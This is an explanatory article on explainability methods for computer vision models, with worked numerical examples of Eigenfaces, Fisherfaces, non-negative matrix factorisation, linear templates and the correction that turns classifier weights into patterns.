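# Explanation methods for computer vision: inspecting parameters, analysing predictions and investigating the model

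## What it means to explain a vision model, and three ways to do it

Explanation methods for computer vision help people understand how a program reaches its conclusions about images. Engineers train such a program on photographs labelled with the right answers, and an optimisation routine adjusts the program's internal numbers until most of its answers are correct. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished program follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to recover it afterwards. The field that tries to do this is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. In vision, its products range from pictures of what a face recogniser learned to coloured overlays on an X-ray that mark the region behind a diagnosis.

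A model can score well on a test and still need explaining. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual performance measures need only the predictions and the correct labels, and that people ask for explanations when those measures leave out something they care about. Samek and Müller (2019) give an example in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* from PASCAL VOC, a competition in recognising everyday objects. The winning method recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails, and often did not detect the object at all. It did well because the test photographs also showed boats on water and trains on rails, and it would presumably fail to recognise a boat on a trailer. Researchers call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but picked up the answers from the questioner's reactions. The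 term covers any use of a cue that gives the right answer only because it happens to accompany the true cue in the data.

### Images, scores and parameters

An image enters the program as a list of numbers. A grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and a colour photograph of the same size is a list of 30,000, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space with one axis for each entry. A classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns a score for each category. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) writes the output for K categories as a vector of K real numbers. In most systems the category with the highest score is the prediction.

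The simplest useful classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. The weights are its parameters, the numbers set by training.

A deep network does something similar many times, in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below and then, in the most common design, applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the unit's activation for that image. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small learned filters at every position in the image. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the whole network as ŷ = g(f(x)), where the backbone f turns an image x into a set of features and the head g turns those features into a prediction ŷ.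 According to the survey, most research concerns g and the features it receives, while work on f is at an early stage and deals mainly with its top layers.

The ReLU looks like a detail, yet it accounts for much of the difficulty in explaining networks. Take a network with two pixels and two hidden units:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The image (3, 1) gives activations of 2 and 0 and a score of 2. The image (1, 3) gives 0 and 2, and again a score of 2. Now brighten the first pixel slightly. In the first image the score goes up, and in the second it goes down. Whether the first pixel counts for or against the category therefore has no answer until somebody says which image they mean. (Without the ReLUs the two sums would cancel and the score would be zero for every image, so the network cannot do without them.)

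Anyone can check that network by hand. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019) puts the widely used network VGG-19 at about 144 million parameters. Another, ResNet, has about 50 million and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image. All of these numbers can be inspected, but a person cannot follow the whole calculation.

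### One prediction or the whole model

A doctor looking at an X-ray wants a local explanation of why the system flagged that patient, while a regulator may want a global explanation of how the system behaves in general. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) defines local explanation as finding what each input feature contributed to one particular prediction, and notes that such methods are also called attribution methods. The features of an image are usually pixels, so the contribution scores form an array of the same shape as the image, and researchers display them as a heatmap.

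For a linear classifier, the local and global explanations are nearly the same, since a pixel's weight is the same in every image. For a network with ReLUs they differ, as the two-pixel case shows. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, a kind of heatmap that marks the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Wan and colleagues call explanations between local and global semi-local. For example, an explanation of what a network treats as typical of cars covers more than one photograph but less than the whole model.

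Most explanations of deep networks are post hoc, meaning that a researcher applies a separate procedure to a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose workings people can understand from the start. One example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have named, such as an enlarged heart, and then derives its diagnosis from those alone. Post hoc methods let researchers keep using an accurate model. However, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) puts it, the explanation is "an output of the explanation method, not of the model", so it can be clear and convincing and still misdescribe the computation. The degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person, is usually called faithfulness. Lipton points out that human explanations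 have the same problem, because people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

### Three strategies on a three-pixel classifier

Suppose a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0) scores four images of three pixels each. Each pixel's contribution to an image's score is its value times its weight.

| Image | Pixel values | Score | Pixel contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 3) | 1 | (2, −1, 0) |
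| B | (0.5, 0, 3) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| C | (0.9, 0.8, 0) | 1 | (1.8, −0.8, 0) |
| D | (0.55, 0.1, 0) | 1 | (1.1, −0.1, 0) |

Someone who saw only the scores could not tell these images apart.

The weights show what the classifier learned in training. For every image, brightness in the first pixel raises the score, brightness in the second lowers it, and the third pixel has no effect. Parameter investigation means displaying or analysing learned values in this way, without examining a particular prediction.

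The contributions show why a given image got its score. Image A scored 1 because its first pixel added 2 and its second subtracted 1. Image B got the same score from its first pixel alone. The third pixel contributed nothing to either score, although it is the brightest in both images and might well draw a person's attention. Explaining, after training, why the model gave a certain output for a certain input is called post hoc prediction analysis.

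The third strategy, model investigation, describes a model's representation or behaviour across many inputs, so it needs the whole collection. If we group the four images by their pixel values, A goes with B, since both have a bright third pixel, and C goes with D. If we group them by their contributions instead, A goes with C, because in both a large contribution from the first pixel outweighs an opposing one from the second, and B goes with D, because in both a moderate contribution from the first pixel makes up nearly all of the score. The classifier therefore reaches a score of 1 in two different ways on this dataset, which neither the weights nor any single row of the table shows. Unlike reading the weights, model investigation depends on the data. If A and C were removed from the collection, one of the two ways would disappear, although the classifier would be unchanged.

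Even in this small example, the contributions depend on what a pixel value of zero stands for. Engineers often shift pixel values before they classify an image, and here they might subtract 0.5 from every pixel. To keep the scores the same, the classifier then has to add a constant of 0.5. Image B becomes (0, −0.5, 2.5), and its contributions become (0, 0.5, 0) plus the constant. The photograph, the score and the weights haven't changed, but the credit has moved from the first pixel to the second. Neither account is wrong, because people choose what zero stands for, and it was black in the first version and a dim grey in the second. Designing an explanation method for a deep network involves many more choices of this kind.

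Weights can be misread in a different way. Lipton notes that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight is an accurate description of what the model computes, but it alone does not support conclusions about vaccines or, in a vision model, about how a pixel relates to a face.

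### Where four well-known methods fall

Viewing the principal components of Eigenfaces, an early face recognition method, is a way of inspecting parameters. The components are the directions along which the training faces vary most, and each has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a ghostly face. *Beyond Correlation* (2025) draws the same distinction between parameters and predictions. It builds comparable pictures from a neural network's learned weights, calls them a visualisation in "weight-space", and contrasts them with attributions computed from the input. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) instead lists principal component analysis among methods that come before any model. That is fair when an analyst uses the technique to explore data, but in a face recogniser that uses the components to compare people, they are part of the model.

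Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides one prediction among the pixels of one image. It uses the network's weights and activations, but it belongs with the methods that analyse predictions because its result concerns a single image. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise places it under heatmapping and keeps a separate group for the analysis of a model's overall representation. Whether LRP counts as "model-agnostic" depends on the definition. *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (2019), a study of how patients walk, adopts LRP on the grounds that post hoc methods work with any classifier. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* uses a stricter definition, under which a model-agnostic method may not use internal signals such as activations, so LRP would not qualify.

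Two other methods fall between categories. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced one of them, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups LRP heatmaps to find a classifier's typical and atypical strategies. It starts from explained predictions and ends with claims about the model. Samek and Müller class it as an explanation of model behaviour, and the gait study discusses it under model explanation, but Wan and colleagues list it among local methods because the heatmaps it groups come from individual samples. Model investigation seems the better category, since nobody runs SpRAy to learn about one photograph. However, an error in the heatmaps will carry through to the groups.

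The Gaussian process latent variable model, or GP-LVM, represents each image by a few coordinates in a learned space. With two coordinates, a whole dataset fits on one plot. The coordinates are fitted to the data, so they are parameters by the definition above, but people rarely need their individual values. They use the plot to see how the model represents the dataset, including which images lie close together and where the gaps are. Published classifications of such plots also differ. Lipton treats two-dimensional maps of a network's learned representation as post hoc visualisation, while the medical imaging survey groups t-SNE, a popular technique for drawing such maps, with principal components as a method used before modelling.

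### Other ways of sorting the same methods

The division into parameters, predictions and models is one of several, and the published ones cut the field along different lines.

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Transparency has three levels: a person may be able to work through the entire model in reasonable time, make sense of each part, including the parameters, or know what the training algorithm will do. Reading weights belongs to the second level, while heatmaps and two-dimensional plots are both post hoc. The scheme therefore separates the first of the three strategies from the other two but doesn't distinguish between those two. Lipton also denies that simple kinds of model are inherently transparent, because a linear classifier with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree,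 is harder to understand than a compact neural network. He says the division between transparency and post hoc explanation "is not absolute", because some post hoc techniques try to discover what particular parameters are for.

In *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) cover only post hoc methods and divide them into those that explain what a model has learned and those that explain why it behaved in a certain way. They then divide each group into methods tied to one kind of model and methods that work with any. The first division is close to the distinction between investigating a model and analysing a prediction, but the boundary is unclear. The "why" group includes explanations of "a single prediction or a group of predictions", which would seem to cover a cluster of heatmaps, even though such a cluster reveals what the model has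 learned. The "what" group includes a network that classifies birds and other objects by comparing image patches with learned examples. They call this network interpretable "by design", so it is odd to include it under post hoc explanation.

The three-way division most closely resembles Samek and Müller's list of four types of explanation. The first three concern learned representations (what a unit inside the network encodes, or what the network represents as a typical "car"), individual predictions, and the behaviour of the model as a whole. The fourth explains a classifier through representative training examples. None of the four covers parameters as such. Later in the same chapter, Samek and Müller discuss SpRAy alongside methods that test which concepts the hidden units encode, and call both meta-explanations. This grouping combines representation and behaviour, much as "model investigation"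 does here. The fourth type has no counterpart among the three strategies, because it traces a model's behaviour back to its training data.

Wan and colleagues give up on a single list. They describe each method along four dimensions, each with its own question:

- Intent: did the designers build the explanation into the model, or does it come afterwards?
- Object: does it concern one sample, a category or concept, or the entire model?
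- Presentation: does it come out as a number, a heatmap, a tree or graph, a named concept, or an example?
- Methodology: does it rest on observed associations, on interventions, or on counterfactual inputs?

Under this scheme, LRP is post hoc, local, presented as a heatmap and based on association. The values are non-hierarchical tags, and a method can have several on one dimension, so the scheme can also describe a hybrid like SpRAy. The dimensions are somewhat redundant because, according to the survey, the first three largely determine the fourth.

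Other overviews group methods by the question a user would ask. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) assigns heatmaps to "Where does the model look?", concept bottlenecks to "What is the model thinking?" and comparisons with stored prototypes to "What case does this data resemble?". These questions are easy to remember, but they describe the model as if it could look and think, and a display of learned components such as Eigenfaces does not clearly fit any of them.

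Sorting methods by what they examine has a drawback, because it ignores whether anyone designed the model to be explained. A researcher could apply all three kinds of method to a concept bottleneck model, by reading its weights, analysing one of its diagnoses, or studying its behaviour across a whole hospital's scans. But the sorting does separate three kinds of mistake. A learned weight is exactly the number the model uses, so only the interpretation of it can be wrong. A heatmap can misrepresent the model, however carefully people read it. A claim about strategies across a dataset can fail because the heatmaps it relies on are unfaithful, the grouping is arbitrary, or the images differ from those the model will process in use. Lipton accordingly asks for different evidence, because an author can show directly that a model is transparent in a stated sense, while a post hoc method needs a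 clear objective and a demonstration that its explanations meet it.

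## Eigenfaces: principal components viewed as images

Eigenfaces are the principal components of a collection of face photographs, displayed as images. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, applied principal component analysis (PCA), a long-established statistical technique, to face photographs so that they could store each one as a short list of numbers. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, used such lists to tell people apart and named the images eigenfaces.

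Interpretability was part of the appeal of eigenfaces. In *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, Turk (2013) recalls that he and Pentland wanted to avoid the "black box" of neural networks so that they could understand and debug their method. Anyone can display their recogniser's parameters as images and see something like a face, but it is less obvious how much of the recogniser's behaviour those images explain.

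### Computing the eigenfaces

The method starts with M photographs of faces, written as vectors x₁, …, x_M. Their pixel-by-pixel average is the mean face x̄. Subtracting it from a photograph gives the deviation φᵢ = xᵢ − x̄, which shows where that face is brighter or darker than average.

The covariance matrix combines the deviations:

C = (1/M) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The covariance matrix has a row and a column for every pixel. The entry for two pixels is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive if they tend to be bright together and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. The diagonal holds the variance of each pixel.

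The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the unit vectors u that C scales without turning (Cu = λu). The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the photographs along u. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. Some of a component's entries are negative, so Sirovich and Kirby added a constant to every entry before displaying the component as a picture. Pixels that contribute nothing to the component then appear as plain background grey.

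A small example with four images of two pixels each shows the calculation. Their brightness values are (7, 6), (3, 4), (6, 7) and (4, 3). The mean is (5, 5), and the deviations from it are (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). For each pixel, the squared deviations add up to 10, and the products of the two pixels' deviations add up to 8. Dividing these sums by four gives a covariance matrix with rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5).

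Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the other eigenvalue is 0.5. The first component therefore accounts for 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 90% of the variance. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.71, 0.71). Viewed as an image, it is two equally bright pixels, so it represents overall brightness. The second component is (0.71, −0.71), a bright pixel beside a dark one, and represents the contrast between them.

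An image's coordinate on a component is wₖ = uₖᵀ(x − x̄). The image (7, 6) has coordinates 2.12 and 0.71. Adding the components back to the mean in those amounts, x̄ + Σ wₖuₖ, rebuilds the image exactly. If we keep only the first component, however, both (7, 6) and (6, 7) come back as (6.5, 6.5). We have halved the storage and lost the contrast. (Plotting a collection by its first two coordinates makes a map of it, a use of PCA that the Gaussian process latent variable model generalises.)

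With real photographs the covariance matrix is enormous. At 128 by 128 pixels it has 16,384 rows and as many columns, and Sirovich and Kirby considered it beyond any computer then in prospect. They worked instead with a matrix that has one row and one column per photograph. Place the deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix A, so that C = AAᵀ/M, and find the eigenvectors v of the small matrix AᵀA:

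AᵀAv = κv

Multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = κ(Av). So Av is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue κ/M, and only needs to be scaled to length 1. With 16 photographs, the calculation needs a 16-by-16 matrix. Girod (2013) calls this the Sirovich and Kirby algorithm in *Eigenimages*, a set of Stanford lecture slides.

In this shortcut, each eigenface Av is a weighted sum of the training photographs' deviations from their mean, which is why eigenfaces look like faces. Two photographs yield one eigenface, the difference between them, and 16 photographs yield at most 15, however many pixels they have.

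### From storing faces to recognising them

Sirovich and Kirby collected 115 photographs, mostly of male students passing by at Brown University. They deliberately kept the group uniform, aligned the faces by eye using a cross-hair through the pupils, and cropped most of the pictures to the eyes and nose. With about 40 components, they could rebuild a face to within 3% error. They also tested 40 components on three people outside the collection. The error was 3.9% and 2.4% for two women, and 7.8% for a person photographed in deliberately poor light. The components evidently generalised beyond the 115 faces they came from, although three people is a small test. The test also measured how well the method rebuilds a face, which is easier than identifying whose it is.

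Turk and Pentland's recogniser stores a set of coordinates for each known person, averaged over that person's photographs. To identify the person in a new photograph, it computes the photograph's coordinates and picks the person whose stored coordinates are nearest. If even the nearest are too far away, it labels the face "unknown".

Very different images can share the same coordinates, so a further check is necessary. In the two-pixel example with only the brightness component kept, the image (8, 2) has a coordinate of zero, like the mean face. It differs from the four original images in the part that the component cannot rebuild, which has a length of 4.24, compared with 0.71 for each of them. Turk and Pentland call this length the distance from face space, where face space is the set of all images that a mixture of the kept eigenfaces can produce. They reported relative distances of 29.8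 and 58.5 for two of their training faces, and 5,217.4 for a picture that was not a face.

For the main experiment they photographed 16 people in every combination of three lighting conditions, three head orientations and three head sizes. They trained on one photograph per person, all taken under the same conditions, kept seven eigenfaces, and classified the whole database. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

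| What differed from the training photographs | Correct when every image gets a name | Share rejected as unknown to avoid all errors | Correct when 20% are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| Head orientation | 85% | 39% | 94% |
| Head size | 64% | 60% | 74% |

The pattern makes sense for a method that compares images pixel by pixel. Turk and Pentland point out that neighbouring pixels stay correlated when the lighting changes. A change of size, however, moves the eyes and mouth onto different pixels.

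The database of more than 2,500 images was less varied than its size suggests, since 27 photographs of each of 16 people make only 432, and storing each one at six resolutions would account for the rest. Turk and Pentland also acknowledge that the background was "a significant part of the image used to classify the faces", so some of the correct answers may have come from a Clever Hans strategy. Looking at the eigenfaces does help here, because any pattern outside the outline of the head means that the background affects the coordinates. Turk and Pentland later faded out the edges of each image to reduce the problem.

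### Variance is not identity

The first few eigenfaces account for the most variance among the photographs, but they aren't necessarily the features by which the system recognises people. In the two-pixel example, suppose (7, 6) and (4, 3) are photographs of Ann in bright and dim light, and (6, 7) and (3, 4) are photographs of Ben in the same two lights. The first pixel is brighter than the second in both photographs of Ann and darker in both photographs of Ben. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance but measures only the light, while the second, with the remaining 10%, contains everything that distinguishes Ann from Ben. Even with both components, a recogniser that matches each photograph to the nearest other one would confuse the two people, because Ann in bright light is 1.41 away from Ben in bright light and 4.24 away from herself in dim light.

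Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, made this objection about real faces. PCA maximises all the variation in a collection, including variation between photographs of the same person. They proposed Fisherfaces, which use the names attached to the training photographs. If S_B measures the scatter between different people's averages and S_W the scatter among photographs of the same person, the best single direction u maximises

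uᵀS_Bu / uᵀS_Wu

For Ann and Ben, this picks out the contrast between the pixels. But neither person varies in that direction, so the ratio's denominator is zero. The same problem arises with real photographs, because there are far fewer photographs than pixels. Belhumeur and colleagues therefore use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before applying the ratio.

"Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces" tested both methods on 330 photographs of five people from a Harvard collection in which the direction of the light varied systematically. When the training images were lit from within 15 degrees of the camera's axis and the test images from 45 degrees, ten eigenfaces gave 41.5% errors and Fisherfaces gave 4.6%. When the training images combined near-frontal and extreme lighting and the test images were lit from angles in between, four eigenfaces gave 75.4% errors at 45 degrees, close to the 80% expected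 from guessing. Turk and Pentland's 96% accuracy under changed lighting presumably reflects milder changes.

The leading eigenfaces partly encode lighting. Ignoring the first three and using the next ten cut the errors at 45 degrees from 41.5% to 27.7%. On a separate Yale collection of 16 people, which also varied expression and glasses, dropping the first three cut errors on closely cropped faces from 24.4% to 15.3%, while Fisherfaces had an error rate of 7.3% on the same pictures. Belhumeur and colleagues think it unlikely that the first three components encode only lighting, so discarding them probably also loses some information about identity.

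*Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* tested whether a face was wearing glasses, and this experiment, the paper's smallest, is the most relevant to using eigenfaces as explanations. PCA never uses the labels, so a given set of photographs produces the same eigenfaces whether the task is to name the person or to detect glasses. The eigenfaces therefore cannot by themselves explain success at either task. Ten eigenfaces failed to detect glasses reliably, with 52.6% errors, while one Fisherface, trained on the glasses labels, gave 5.3%. (Those percentages match 20 and 2 errors out of 38, although the paper gives the number of images as 36.) The Fisherface looks like a template for glasses and, like the weights of a trained classifier, does bear on the decision.

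The sign of an eigenface is also arbitrary. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, so a nose that looks bright in the picture could just as well be dark. An eigenface shows only how regions change relative to each other, for example that the nose gets brighter as the forehead gets darker.

When two eigenvalues are equal, even the pattern is arbitrary. The deviations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, so the components could be the two separate pixels, brightness and contrast, or any other perpendicular pair. Exact ties are rare in photographs, but near-ties cause a similar problem because small changes in the data can change the patterns. In this example, a slight correlation between the pixels would make the components brightness and contrast, while a slightly larger variance in one pixel, without any correlation, would make them the separate pixels.

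Distances within face space do not depend on the axes we use to describe it. If we rotated Turk and Pentland's seven eigenfaces into seven quite different pictures that span the same space, the system would give the same answer for every photograph. An explanation of its answers therefore has to refer to the space as a whole, so we cannot say that the system recognises people by the third eigenface. A change to a photograph that is perpendicular to all seven eigenfaces, for example, leaves its coordinates unchanged whichever axes we use.

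Turk later conceded that the method could not distinguish a change of identity from a change of pose, expression or imaging conditions, and wrote that it was time to retire eigenfaces, even as a baseline.

### Parts that can only add

One response is to look for components that are easier to interpret. In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999), Lee and Seung argued that many eigenfaces have no intuitive meaning because PCA allows both positive and negative entries. Rebuilding a face then involves complicated cancellations, with one eigenface adding brightness that another removes.

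Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out subtraction. It arranges the images as the columns of a matrix V and finds two smaller matrices, W and H, with no negative entries, such that V ≈ WH. The columns of W are basis images, and each column of H gives the amounts of them that make up one face. Since nothing can be subtracted, a basis image must be something present in the faces. On 2,429 face images of 19 by 19 pixels, NMF produced localised parts, while PCA produced ghostly whole faces.

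NMF and PCA represent the three two-pixel images (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) differently. With two basis images, NMF finds the separate pixels, and the third image is their sum. The leading component of PCA is instead the contrast between the pixels, (1, −1). To rebuild (1, 0), PCA starts from the mean, (⅔, ⅔), adds half of (1, −1) and subtracts a sixth of (1, 1), so the second pixel is dark only because these terms cancel.

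NMF's parts are easier to name than eigenfaces, but they are not always unique. For example, if the only images were the two-pixel images (2, 1) and (1, 2), the basis images could be either the separate pixels or the images themselves. NMF also doesn't use the names of the people photographed, so a part shaped like a mouth means that mouths help to rebuild the photographs, not necessarily that they help to tell people apart.

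### A nonlinear classifier on eigenface coordinates

Engineers often use PCA only to reduce the number of values per image, then train a separate classifier on the coordinates. *A Model Explanation System* (Turner, 2016) explains a system of this type. PCA reduces face images of 1,850 pixels to 150 coordinates, and a support vector machine (SVM), trained on 966 examples, assigns each face to one of seven political figures. The SVM compares a new face's coordinates with those of stored training faces and adds up the weighted similarities. The effect of one coordinate therefore depends on all the others, and no eigenface has a fixed weight. The 150 eigenfaces can still be viewed as images, but they are the same for all seven politicians.

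Turner explains single predictions instead. An explanation is a simple statement E that is true of the face in question, such as "this weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold". Its score is

S(E) = P(E is true | the SVM answers "Powell") − P(E is true | the SVM answers anything else)

A statement that held for 90% of the "Powell" cases and 10% of the others would score 0.8, and one that matched the SVM exactly would score 1. In an earlier version, each statement concerned a single eigenface. Turner used that version to explain why the SVM mistook Hugo Chávez for George W. Bush. The later version allows any weighted mixture of eigenfaces. The mixture is an image, and multiplying it pixel by pixel with the photograph (minus the mean face) shows which areas support the answer.

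For a correctly recognised photograph of Colin Powell, the best statement scored 0.865. The areas that supported it included dark shading on the left of his chin and below his left eye. Turner notes that in many of the training photographs of Powell, the light comes from his right. So the SVM seems to have partly learned the direction of the light. Inspecting the eigenfaces would not have revealed this, because they contain nothing specific to Powell.

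The statement is still an approximation of the SVM, and Turner measured its score on random coordinates drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, not on photographs. Turner also altered the photograph until the statement became false, but showing that the SVM would change its answer would be a stronger and more direct test of the lighting cue.

### Eigenimages trained with labels

*Beyond Correlation* uses labels, as Fisherfaces do, and explicitly aims to make the images interpretable. Covariance measures only linear relations. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, for example, x and x² have zero correlation, even though x completely determines x². The paper's methods therefore try to measure statistical dependence more generally. For a candidate weight vector, they project each image onto that vector and onto a random direction perpendicular to it. Training makes the two resulting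 numbers dependent within each class and independent across the whole dataset. The methods have linear and neural versions, and some share layers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images.

The tests used handwritten digits and a set of 2,500 male and female faces, all at 28 by 28 pixels. For interpretability, ten eigenimages per method received hand-given marks between 0 and 1 for how recognisable they were. Accuracy came from classifying each test image by its nearest neighbours in the learned features. Some of the results for faces were:

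| Method | Recognisability (out of 10) | Accuracy, male or female |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4.3 | not reported |
| Autoencoder alone, last layer | 6.5 | 81.6% |
| Dependence method, linear | 5.8 | 90.9% |
| Correlation-based variant with autoencoder, last layer | 8.2 | 90.1% |

The supervised eigenimages were more recognisable than ordinary eigenfaces, and the linear method scored 90.9%, against 81.2% for linear discriminant analysis, the technique behind Fisherfaces. Results for the digits were less consistent. A neural version of the dependence method scored 7.6 for recognisability, against 3.2 for PCA, but one proposed method, which was unsupervised, scored 2.7.

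Some of the headline claims are not supported by the reported results. The stated 66% gain in interpretability over discriminant analysis on digits comes from dividing a score for faces (5.8) by a score for digits (3.5). The abstract gives an accuracy gain of up to 17.4% over discriminant analysis, but the largest gain in the published accuracy table is about 14%.

The table above also suggests a limit to recognisability scores. The autoencoder's eigenimages were more recognisable than those of the linear dependence method, but its features were over nine percentage points less accurate. Recognisability scores measure how plausible a picture looks, so they cannot establish faithfulness. The pictures from the neural versions are also incomplete, because they come from one layer's weights and leave out what the other layers do.

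## Reading the weights of trained image classifiers

Unlike eigenfaces, a trained classifier's weights depend on the task, and the classifier uses them to compute every score. Displaying the weights of a linear classifier therefore explains more than displaying eigenfaces, as long as readers don't treat a weight as a measure of how informative a pixel is. In a deep network, most weights connect one hidden unit to another, so a person can interpret them only after finding out what those units respond to.

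### Templates and first-layer filters

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel, so its weights form an image the same size as its inputs. Researchers call this image a template because the classifier's score measures how well an input matches it.

Suppose a classifier separates vertical from horizontal bars in images of three by three pixels, where a bar fills either the middle column or the middle row. Weights of (0, 1, 0) for the top row, (−1, 0, −1) for the middle row and (0, 1, 0) for the bottom row separate the two categories. A vertical bar scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and a horizontal bar scores −1 + 0 − 1 = −2. Displayed with grey for zero, the template is bright at the top and bottom, dark at the left and right, and grey in the corners and the centre. It doesn't look much like a vertical bar, because the centre pixel is lit in both categories and so cannot help separate them. A template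 shows what distinguishes a category from the alternatives, which may be quite different from what the category looks like.

With more than two categories, each has its own template, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. Adding the same picture to every template would change every score by the same amount and leave the predictions the same, so a template is informative only in comparison with the others.

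Templates are also tied to a position. A vertical bar in the left column scores −1, so the classifier labels it horizontal. Convolutional networks reduce this problem by applying small filters at every position. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition competition in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels and has a red, a green and a blue weight for every pixel, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. Most of these pictures show either parallel light and dark stripes or patches of contrasting colour. The striped filters, called Gabor filters, respond to edges at a particular angle.

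Gabor filters often come in pairs, one the negative of the other, because of the ReLU. The two-pixel network in the first section contains such a pair. After the ReLU, the filter (1, −1) responds only if the first pixel is brighter, so detecting the opposite edge requires another filter, (−1, 1).

First-layer filters are easy to interpret but reveal little about any particular network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) calls it widely accepted that models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. If nearly every network has these filters, they cannot explain why one network confuses two breeds of dog and another does not.

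### A large weight on an uninformative pixel

Suppose a linear classifier has to tell from two pixels whether a signal lamp is on. The first pixel shows the lamp and the second shows the wall beside it. Daylight falls on both:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is the lamp's own light and the noise is the daylight, both measured as deviations from their averages. They are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals the signal exactly, while any other weights would rescale the signal or leave some daylight in. The wall's weight is therefore as large in magnitude as the lamp's, although the wall's brightness alone carries no information about whether the lamp is on.

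Haufe and colleagues raised this objection in 2014 about classifiers trained on recordings of brain activity. Researchers often displayed these classifiers' weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* describes the usual interpretation, in which the sign of a weight shows during which of two tasks a location is more active, and the size of the weight shows how important the location is. Both inferences fail in the lamp example, because the wall is no darker when the lamp is on and a map of important pixels should not include it.

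The correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The variance of x₁ is 2, because it contains both lamp and daylight. The variance of x₂ is 1, and the covariance between them is also 1, because they share the daylight. The matrix therefore has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives

(2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

In general, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one input and the classifier's output, divided by the variance of that output, which is 1 here. The pattern correctly locates the signal in the first pixel.

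This corrects the inference from weights to data, but it does not describe the classifier any better. If someone painted the wall white, x₂ would rise and the score would fall, which follows from the weight of −1 but not from the pattern's value of 0. The difference is clearer with a third pixel that shows a reflection of the lamp plus its own independent noise.

| Pixel | What it contains | Weight | Pattern |
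|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | signal + daylight | 1 | 1 |
| Wall | daylight | −1 | 0 |
| Reflection | signal + separate noise | 0 | 1 |

The classifier doesn't use the reflection, since the first two pixels already recover the signal perfectly. But the reflection brightens when the lamp is on, so its pattern entry is 1. The pattern shows where the images contain information about the lamp, while the weights show what the classifier uses.

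The correction assumes that the output is a linear function of the inputs and that the covariance comes from representative images. Interpreting the pattern as showing where the signal is also requires assuming that the noise is unrelated to the signal. If the lamp were on mainly at night, the wall would get a negative entry even though none of the lamp's light reached it. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)*, a guide to software for analysing brain recordings, points out that the corrected pattern is equivalent to the difference between the two classes' average recordings, and treats this as a useful check on the analysis. Anyone could compute that difference without training a classifier, which confirms that the pattern mostly describes the data.

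### Why deeper weights need identified units

A first-layer filter has three weights at each position, which a screen can show as one colour. A filter in the next layer has dozens of weights or more at each position, one for each first-layer filter that feeds into it. These weights multiply the activations of the first-layer filters, so a bright spot in a picture of the weights would not represent light in the photograph.

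These weights can still be compressed into a picture. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) use the non-negative factorisation described in the previous section to reduce the many input channels to three, which they display as red, green and blue. The pictures have neat spatial structure, so they are a quick check that a network has learned something, but they do not show what it has learned. Some of the structure may have little to do with objects. For example, *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of several common networks, all of which pool their activations before the final layers.

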